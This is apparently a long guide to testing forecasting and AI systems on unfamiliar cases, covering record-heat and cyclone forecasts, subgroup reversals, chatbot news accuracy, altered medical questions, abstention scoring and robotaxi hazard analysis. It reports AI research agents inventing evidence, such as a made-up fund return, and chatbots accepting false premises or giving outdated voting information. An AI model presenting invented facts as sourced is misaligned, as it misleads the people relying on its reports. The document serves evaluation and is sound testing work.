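The mean forecast is more accurate than the physics run overall but less accurate on the record days, and it never predicts a record, even though both use the same information. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts. If the hot days reached 45°C instead of 41°C, the mean forecast would be 6°C too low on the days the physics run gets right, up from 4°C. An error that grows with the margin of the record therefore doesn't prove that a model's predictions are capped.

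The physics run's advantage on record days is also less useful than it looks, because nobody knows in advance which days will set records. Half of the run's 32 record forecasts are false alarms. A probability forecast, such as "a 50% chance of 41°C", would be more useful than either single number.

### Scoring a forecast for what it claims

The score should match the kind of forecast the model is supposed to make. Squared error suits a forecast of the mean, while absolute error suits a forecast of the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For the probability of an event, testers can use the Brier score, where lower is better. It equals (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

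In the invented town, a model that gives a 50% chance of a record on the 32 days and a 6% chance on the other 68 has an average Brier score of 0.12. The physics run, read as a plain yes or no, scores 0.20. A constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16, which is better than the physics run, so a test needs a simple baseline as well as a sophisticated one. Forecasters express the comparison as skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the baseline's. The probability forecast has a skill of 26% against the constant forecast.

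For a forecast of the whole range of temperatures, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E is the average. E|X − y| is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the subtracted part offsets the penalty for spreading the forecast over several values. If the forecast is a single number, that part is zero and the score is the absolute error. On a day that reaches 41°C, an even split between 33°C and 41°C scores 4 − 2 = 2, while a single forecast of 37°C scores 4.

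To focus on extremes, testers can raise every value below a chosen threshold to that threshold before calculating the score. Mild days then affect the score only if the model gave a false alarm. Because all days stay in the test, the score still penalizes exaggeration and avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Weather centres produce probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 with 64 members and WeatherGen with 56. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and lead times of 12 to 120 hours. Weather centres rarely issue raw output, so the comparison also included a version of the physics ensemble with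 a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Heat records in 2022 | Records above every member | Brier skill against raw physics ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics ensemble | 39–45% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

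The ranges for missed records cover the different lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts 72 hours ahead. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 members of the physics ensemble had forecast both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The share of missed records is the most striking figure but the weakest evidence. It is calculated only from days when a record occurred, so it is another measure that a system can improve by exaggerating. For example, the corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 but forecast far more records than happened. The raw ensemble missed so many mainly because its members were too similar to one another, a known fault that weather centres routinely correct. The Brier scores are better evidence because they also count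 false alarms, and both AI ensembles beat the corrected physics ensemble on them.

### The choice of reference data

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell on the globe, so each comparison depends on an estimate of the actual temperatures. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which its forecasts start. In 2022 this analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799. Only 317,268 appeared in both, partly because the operational analysis has a finer grid and picks up more detail in mountains.

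The ranking depended on which dataset the forecasts were tested against. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. But a version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, that was trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 and did worst of all the models against the operational analysis. AI models pick up the quirks of the data they train on, and reproducing those quirks raises their scores when they are tested against the same kind of data.

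Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, whose data neither AI ensemble had been directly trained on. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The AI ensembles entirely missed 50–52% of the station records, against 62–63% for the physics ensemble. They still did better than the physics ensemble, but their miss rates were higher than the low rates in the table. Part of the difference is probably because a forecast for a cell many kilometres wide tends to smooth out conditions at a single station. The station figures are more relevant to a warning service, though, because people live at particular places.

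### Cyclone tracks and winds

Heat is a favourable case for AI models because temperature varies smoothly and there are many records to learn from and test on. Tropical cyclones are rarer and more compact. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* For 53 storms in 2025, they compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with operational GenCast and with FGN, the model that produces WeatherNext 2.

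They scored each ensemble on the probability it had assigned to the storm's true position. This is fairer than measuring the distance to the average track. If half the members predict that a storm will pass left of an island and half predict that it will pass right, the average track crosses the island, a path that no member predicted. Compared with the physics ensemble, FGN scored better on about 90% of the storms they could score, and GenCast scored better on 78%.

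The test scored only 41 of the 53 storms, because it required at least ten members of each ensemble to contain the storm at five or more lead times. This requirement excludes storms that a model largely failed to produce. The exclusion probably doesn't favor the AI models, since on average 79% of FGN's members contained the observed storm, compared with 66% for the physics ensemble. But the test included only storms that really formed, so it can't measure how often a model predicts a storm that never forms.

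The AI models' peak winds were too weak, whereas the physics ensemble's were within 10% of the operational analysis. Averaging explains the muted heat forecasts but not these weak winds, because Chalumeau and colleagues took each member's peak wind before averaging. The AI models' winds and pressures resembled those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. Developers trained both models on ERA5 before fine-tuning them on the sharper operational analysis, so the weakness may come from ERA5, though the study does not establish this.

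Not all benchmarks agree on tracks. Chalumeau and colleagues cite *TCBench*, another benchmark from 2026, in which a US physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles at forecasting tracks. The two rankings are hard to compare because the models, seasons and scoring rules differed.

### How far the dispute is settled

Wessel and colleagues have shown that AI models as a class are not worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record heat. In 2022, probabilistic AI models forecast record heat better than ECMWF's operational physics ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to have trouble with records like other AI models, because they train on the same historical data. ECMWF has since increased the ensemble's resolution, so the margin may have changed.

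The difference between a mean and a single run may not account for everything Zhang and colleagues found. One of their checks varied the threshold for counting a forecast as a record. In the invented town, counting any forecast above 36°C as a record would give the mean forecast the same alarms as the physics run, so the muting would do no harm. In the real data, HRES still gave fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. The adjustment was rough because it used one typical forecast spread for each place and month, regardless of how uncertain the particular day was. Wessel and colleagues cite recent work in which single-number AI forecasts, after statistical adjustment, contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones. The two results point in opposite directions, and finding out why would require running both methods on the same forecasts.

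The reply also does not answer Sun and colleagues. A July temperature that breaks London's record would be ordinary in Seville, so a model trained on global data has had many examples of such heat. Predicting local records is therefore an easier test than predicting strong cyclones after removing every one on Earth from the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out problems beyond the training data, and suggest removing extremes and retraining as one way to investigate.

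For an agency choosing a model, the type of output matters more than whether the model uses physics or AI. If the agency issues a warning whenever a single forecast number crosses a threshold, a model that predicts the mean will lead it to warn too rarely, and Zhang's results apply in full. If the agency uses probabilities, it should test them against a corrected physics ensemble and readings from its own gauges. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics and AI models in parallel. The cyclone results support this, since one model may better forecast a storm's track and another its winds.

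### Subgroups that reverse the average

A good average score can hide poor forecasts of particular cases, even within one type of weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. These turns are most dangerous for coastal towns that expect the storm to miss them.

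In some datasets, the model that looks best overall is the wrong choice for a large subgroup. Researchers have often observed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, and some have taken this to mean that choosing the most accurate model is safe. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for exceptions with a method they call OODSelect. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

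The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with accuracy on familiar data. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises.

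The largest reversal was in chest X-rays. The models had trained on four collections of X-rays and were tested on detecting any abnormality in images from a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between performance on familiar and new X-rays was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the new images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset. This is probably because models learn shortcuts, features that go with the right answer in the training hospitals but not elsewhere. Among wildlife-camera photographs, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones tended to show animals centred and in daylight.

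An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the correlation on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied across datasets, from 6% of a set of drawings to about three-quarters of the X-rays.

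However, a hospital can't easily act on the finding, because no simple description identifies the members of the X-ray subset, although it contained somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Testers who have labels for age, scanner or diagnosis should start with those, then use OODSelect to check whether the labels have missed something.

When each subgroup has few test cases, a good model can do badly in its worst subgroup by chance. Suppose the flood model truly detects 90% of floods in each of the desk's 12 districts, and the test includes ten floods per district. The chance that it detects seven or fewer in any one district is 7%. If the districts' results are independent, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is 1 − 0.93¹², or about 58%. The desk requires at least 80% in every district, so this model would fail more often than not.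 Testers should print the number of floods beside each percentage and check a failing district on fresh floods before concluding that the model is at fault. They should not drop the district from the report.

### When unfamiliar data become familiar

A held-out test loses its value if a model has trained on the test data or on data much like them. For years, researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar distortions. The classifiers had trained on clean photographs, so the distortions were new to them. Developers now train classifiers on billions of images from the web, many of them blurred or noisy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of one such collection that easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar distortions rather than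 an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths and tested how well 58 models sorted the images into 16 categories. For comparison, 19 people did the same task in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image.

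The best models matched or beat the best people. They were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object or when the brightness varied in a checkerboard, and about level on the other three distortions. People still beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed models on similar tests. So AI vision does not always fail on unfamiliar images, although this result covers only the best of 58 models, and many of the others did much worse.

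The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Checking a model only on images that people find hard will therefore miss many of its errors. Because the distortions are artificial, a model that classifies mosaic images correctly may still fail in fog or on images from a new scanner.

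Li and colleagues also trained one model on the distortions to check that the task was possible. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, which confirmed that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. The results also showed how much a model's score can rise when its developers train on the test's distortions, which Li and colleagues ask them not to do.

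## Testing generative systems on new events and unfamiliar questions

Testers can hold a district out of a flood model's training data, but they can rarely do the same kind of test with a language model. Developers train language models on much of the internet and publish little about what that included, so testers have to create unfamiliar questions. They can ask about events that happened after training ended, alter well-known questions, or ask for facts that no source contains.

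For the language model at the flood desk, five kinds of unfamiliar question matter:

| What is unfamiliar | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| A recent event | Is the town bridge open? (It closed an hour ago.) | "Yes", as on older pages |
| A little-covered place or group | How deep is the water in a hamlet that only one page mentions? | The depth in the nearest town |
| The wording | "Can I get to my mum's?" in place of "List the closed roads" | An answer that omits a closure |
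| A detail in a familiar problem | A standard evacuation exercise, but with the river falling | The usual advice to evacuate |
| A question the sources cannot answer | How many people are stranded, when no report gives a number? | An invented number |

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. If thousands of pages describe a bridge as open, "open" is a likely answer, even on the day the bridge closes. A question about a quantity is likely to get a number, and the answer reads equally well whether or not the model had a source for it.

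Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but common tests discourage this. As *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, most of these tests mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero while a wild guess might earn a point.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many of the answers were reliable, but that the chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current and applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. A few answers also changed from day to day, so asking each question only once can miss an error.

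### What web search repairs

Web search gives a model access to pages newer than its training data. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. For two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day stories on six regional BBC services, each in a different language. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each got more than 90% right. GPT-5 got 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%.

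With search switched off, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51–61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing, so they could work out many answers from older knowledge. Testers should also run each question without search, because a question that a model can answer without it is a poor test of new information.

Search does not ensure that a chatbot uses the right page. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors with the help of three AI models. The search had found nothing useful in 39% of them, and the chatbot had misread the right page in only 3%. In another 33%, the chatbot had used a page on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but chatbots answered from English pages that put it at 10–12%. A tester who checked only whether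 the cited page supported the answer would have marked these answers correct.

The chatbots' accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The study's design may have widened the gap, because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder in every language, and the researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favoured English pages. A flood desk that reads reports in two languages should still measure accuracy in each language separately.

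The four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70% when a question contained a false premise. The researchers took real stories and changed one fact in each question. One story described the nine victims of an avalanche, and the question asked who the six survivors were. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false premise 64% of the time. Spotting the error and recovering from it were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but got only 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right. Each chatbot answered only 100 of these questions, all in English and all designed to mislead, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

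Multiple-choice tests also overstate chatbots' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Journalists who grade whole answers find problems even more often. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), staff at 22 public broadcasters assessed four assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Poor sourcing (31%) was more common than factual error (20%).

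More recent tests give mixed results. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) found chatbots repeating false claims both before and after it had published fact-checks of them. The same month, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. (Planted pages and hidden instructions need tests of their own.)

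*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an NPR story about researchers who put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT's one time in ten, although Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Voting rules vary by state and change between elections, much as road closures vary by district and change during a flood.

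### New users and new wording

A system's users can change too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports a "73% average loss" when a model receives prompts from a different time, user group or place. The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost, not a fall in accuracy.

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the English ones by date, type of user and location. They trained three small open models on each of 27 subsets, which produced 81 models. They compared each model with an "oracle", a model trained on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. There were 192 pairings of training and test data for each of the three base models. In each pairing, the model and its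 oracle answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer to each, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

| Test prompts come from | Pairings | Model lost | Model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| A different user group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| A different place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

A loss rate measures how often the oracle was better but not by how much. A model whose answers were all slightly worse than the oracle's would lose 100% of the time but might still be good enough to use.

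The rows are also hard to compare. In the first, the oracle trained on all prompts up to the test period, so much of its training data was as old as the other model's. In the second, the losses are surprisingly large given that, by the study's main measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods. Repetition may explain part of this. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle trained on other prompts from the same people could have had near-copies of the test prompts in its training data.

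The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about the largest chatbots. It is most relevant to an organisation that trains a small model on its own users' messages. If the flood desk trained such a model on its officers' messages, it should test the model on residents' messages before opening the system to them.

Even the same users can phrase one request in many ways. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* describes an experiment in which Mizrahi and colleagues gave 20 models more than 5,000 paraphrased instructions. The wording made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 25 tasks. In 15 tasks, there were pairs of wordings where models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other. A tester who compares two products with a single carefully written prompt may therefore pick the wrong product. It is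 safer to collect several wordings from real users and report the spread of scores.

### Altered twins

An altered twin is a copy of a familiar question with a small change that makes a different answer correct. If a model has only learned to associate the familiar question with its answer, it will tend to give the same answer to the twin.

The best models now score about the same on unaltered medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national exam. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 questions from a US-style exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The score of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, fell from 93% to 84%, while that of Llama-3.3-70B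 fell from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions are also harder, because a model can no longer just pick the most plausible option and must be confident enough to reject all the specific answers. The design is also flawed because "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

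In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, and only MediPhi-Instruct improved on the altered Polish questions. They traced the gain to the model's tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct". Testers should therefore include questions that offer this option when it is wrong.

The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 77% on the original questions to 47% on the altered ones. Some of the altered questions required a complete list of correct statements, which alone lowers scores. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time will get the whole list right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Lasik and colleagues found few signs that the models had memorised the exams, and these were no weaker for the 2026 exams than for the 2015 exams. A large fall on altered questions is therefore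 poor evidence of memorisation by itself.

A better twin of a test question keeps the format and changes only the facts. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical team that wrote 217 pairs of stories about pregnant women, mothers and children. The two stories in each pair differ in as few details as possible but have different correct diagnoses.

| Model | First story correct | Twin wrong, after first correct | Both correct |
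|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 26% | 61% |

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the failures to fixation on the first diagnosis, but their measure counts any wrong answer to the twin, whether or not it repeats that diagnosis. In the published counts, GPT-4o with the researchers' own search method failed 60 of 167 twins after getting the original story right and 18 of 50 after getting it wrong, which is 36% in both cases. Fixation on a correct first diagnosis should have made the first rate higher, so the twins may just have been harder. Testers can check for fixation directly by counting how often the wrong answer to the twin is the right answer to the original.

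Ordinary document search may not help with twins, because it selects passages by their overall similarity to the question and so finds nearly identical passages for two nearly identical stories. Adewuyi and colleagues added separate searches for details that the first search had missed, and instructions to consider every detail. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate on the twins from 26% to 20%. The flood desk could test for the same weakness with "the barrier is holding" and "the barrier is no longer holding".

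Newer models do better on such tests but still fail often, as *MamaBench* and *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) show. In the second study, clinicians wrote cases and listed what a good answer should contain. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had one attempt, and all three missed the same 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians considered critical. Stronger models have come out since.

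Human scores help to interpret how well models do on unfamiliar questions. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the best models scored about 50% on questions designed so that habitual answers would be wrong. Five physicians averaged 66%, so a perfect score was not a realistic standard.

### Invented evidence

Errors are harder to spot when several models pass work to one another. *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), a post on the Predictive Defense blog, describes a team of AI agents built to do the work of intelligence analysts. One agent interviewed the customer, a second chose sources and gave each a trust score, and a third collected material from them. Others weighed competing explanations and wrote the report.

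The design included sensible precautions. The collecting agent had to copy text word for word, without interpreting it. It did not receive the customer's main question, so that it would not favour one conclusion. If it needed to search the open web, it had to mark the results as unverified. Even so, Dimyanoglu concluded that the pipeline did not work.

These precautions could not by themselves have kept invented evidence out. A model may not follow an instruction to copy word for word, so separate software has to check the copy against the page. Trust scores can make the problem worse. The pipeline passed them to the final analysis along with the material, so an invented passage attributed to a trusted source would have arrived with a high score. This was one person's weekend project, so its failure is weak evidence about other pipelines.

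AI research agents do sometimes invent evidence. Researchers at the phone maker Oppo examined about 1,000 reports that such agents had written. Nearly 20% of the errors were invented content, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. One report stated that a fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although no such figure was public. (The 20% is a share of the errors, not of the reports.)

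Invented references have also reached official documents. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found at least six fabricated citations among 67. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. An editor who checked 20 of the 492 footnotes at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding no errors.

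Testers should therefore trace every claim in a test briefing. Software can save each page the system retrieves, record the time of retrieval, and confirm that every quotation appears in the saved copy. A person then checks that the passage supports the claim and concerns the right place and date. Counting citations cannot replace these checks. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy.

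### Writing and grading the questions

For the flood desk, testers might write 50 questions from the past week's reports, plus an altered version of each. They can make a question unanswerable by removing the only report that contains the answer. If the system still gives a number of stranded people, that number did not come from the reports. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls unanswerable questions planted in a test "knowledge-gap canaries."

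Each correct answer needs a time and a source, because a road that was open at noon may be closed by three. Testers also have to check the answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. One question depended on a figure missing from the dataset, another had a garbled correct option, and on a third every model chose the same answer, which differed from the key. No clinician has ruled on these cases, so the models may still be wrong. Testers should also check a sample of the answers marked right, because checking only the missed questions would bias the result: corrections could only raise the models' scores.

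Graders should work blind, without knowing which system or version wrote each answer. Otherwise, they may be more generous to the version they hope will win. Shuffling the answers and removing product names takes little effort.

Many teams use another language model as the grader, which works better for some kinds of answers than others. For the short news facts in Suzgun and colleagues' test, three AI graders all agreed on 95% of answers, although they could have made the same mistakes. In the rubric-based comparison of medical answers, AI graders matched the experts' verdicts on 92.8–94.6% of criteria. The gap was wider in the Polish study, where medical experts accepted 220 of 743 open-ended answers and the AI grader accepted 270. The experts noticed misused medical terms and errors in side remarks, while the AI grader relied more on overlap with the reference answer. Human graders should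 therefore grade a random sample of the same answers to measure how lenient the AI grader is.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

To stop rewarding guesses, testers can deduct points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes choosing a confidence level t and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

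If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

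The rule can reverse a ranking. Two hypothetical systems each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| System B | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66% | 66 − 12 = 54 |

System A is more accurate, but System B scores higher under the rule. B is ahead whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.875 points, which corresponds to a t of about 47%.

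Testers should choose t according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the flood desk judges that naming the wrong flooded village does nine times as much harm as naming the right one does good, t is 0.9, and System A scores −100 while System B scores 30. As with any pass mark, testers should set t before they see the results.

Testers must also decide whether to tell the model the rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating t in the instructions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.8, but does not tell the systems, because it measures how products behave as sold. Stating the threshold can make a large difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to decline only when its confidence was below about 39%. When researchers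 stated a threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose. The flood desk should put its threshold in the system's standing instructions and test with the same instructions.

A system that never answers scores zero, so it ranks above any system with a negative score. Testers should therefore publish the share of questions answered alongside the score, and mix the unanswerable questions with closely matched answerable ones. For example, a system should give the number of people stranded when a report includes it, and decline to answer when no report does.

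## Finding cases the designers left out

Holding out a year of floods, or changing one fact in a question, tests a situation that somebody has already thought of. To find others, testers analyse the design for hazards, search records of incidents and near misses, run simulations, and combine conditions systematically. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has well-documented examples of problems that testing can still miss, because US manufacturers must report safety defects to the government. Its robotaxis have had trouble with situations as ordinary as dark traffic lights, stopped school buses and roadworks.

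### Structured hazard analysis

A hazard analysis starts from a description of how the system works, so it can reveal situations that appear in neither the training data nor the test set. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part of the system. For a river gauge, the team would consider a missing reading, one that is too high, one that arrives late, and one with the wrong sign.

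System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrates on commands. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and consider four ways in which each command could cause harm:

| Problem with the command | Robotaxi: "stop" | Flood desk: "warn the district" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car drives past a stopped school bus | Nobody warns residents before a flood |
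| Harmful in the circumstances | The car stops in front of a fire engine | The warning sends residents onto a flooded road |
| Badly timed | The car stops after passing the bus | The warning arrives after the only road out has flooded |
| Too short or too long | The car moves off while children are crossing | The desk cancels the warning between two flood peaks |

The analysts then look for causes and turn each one into a test. A car might move off too soon because a lorry hides the bus's flashing lights, because another rule in the software takes priority, or because a remote worker gives it the wrong answer.

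The diagram has to include the people and communication links that the system relies on, or the analysis will miss their failures. Including people who didn't build the system, such as bus drivers and firefighters, also helps because designers tend to overlook the same things in the analysis as in the design. The method produces a long list of possible failures without estimating how often each will happen, so the team still has to rank them by harm and likelihood.

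### Incidents and near misses

Real use produces situations that designers didn't anticipate. Testers can look for them by searching a system's logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a request for human help, or two models disagreeing about the same input. At the flood desk, a useful sign would be a duty officer rewriting a briefing before acting on it.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the hinged sign that signals other drivers to wait. Nobody was hurt and the police issued no citation. According to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company found the event through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events.

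However, a system's own logs have gaps. If a car's software does not recognise a school bus, it will not log an encounter with one. The school district in Austin, Texas, had a separate record because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 incidents that the district had documented by 24 November. Testers should look for outside records like these and also check a random sample of the logs in which the software flagged nothing.

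### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can try situations that would be too dangerous to stage. They often start by replaying a recorded incident, then move the bus, add rain or delay a pedestrian by two seconds. A search algorithm can make such changes automatically and keep the ones that bring the car closest to a collision. Hakim and Agrawal used a similar search to steer a simulated hurricane towards the US coast.

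A simple replay becomes unrealistic once the test car behaves differently from the car in the recording. If the test car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may drive through it, because recorded drivers cannot react. More elaborate simulators include drivers who can react, but then the result depends on whether their behaviour is realistic.

The test also has to run long enough. In the school-bus incidents, cars that had stopped or were stopping drove on too soon. A simulation that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted these as successes.

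Before relying on a simulator, testers should check that it can reproduce past failures. If software with a known school-bus fault drives perfectly in the simulator, a perfect run by the corrected software is poor evidence that the fix works.

### Combining conditions

Many failures happen only when two or more conditions occur together. Suppose testers describe each driving situation with ten factors, such as weather, light, road type and the state of the traffic lights, and give each factor four possible values. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all one after another would take about two years.

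Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs. It requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. With three factors that have two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Light | Weather | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Working |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Working |

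The tests cover every pair of night, rain, and unlit traffic lights, but no test combines all three, as a storm that cuts the power after sunset would.

Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one per pair of factors, so covering them all takes at least 720/45 = 16 tests.

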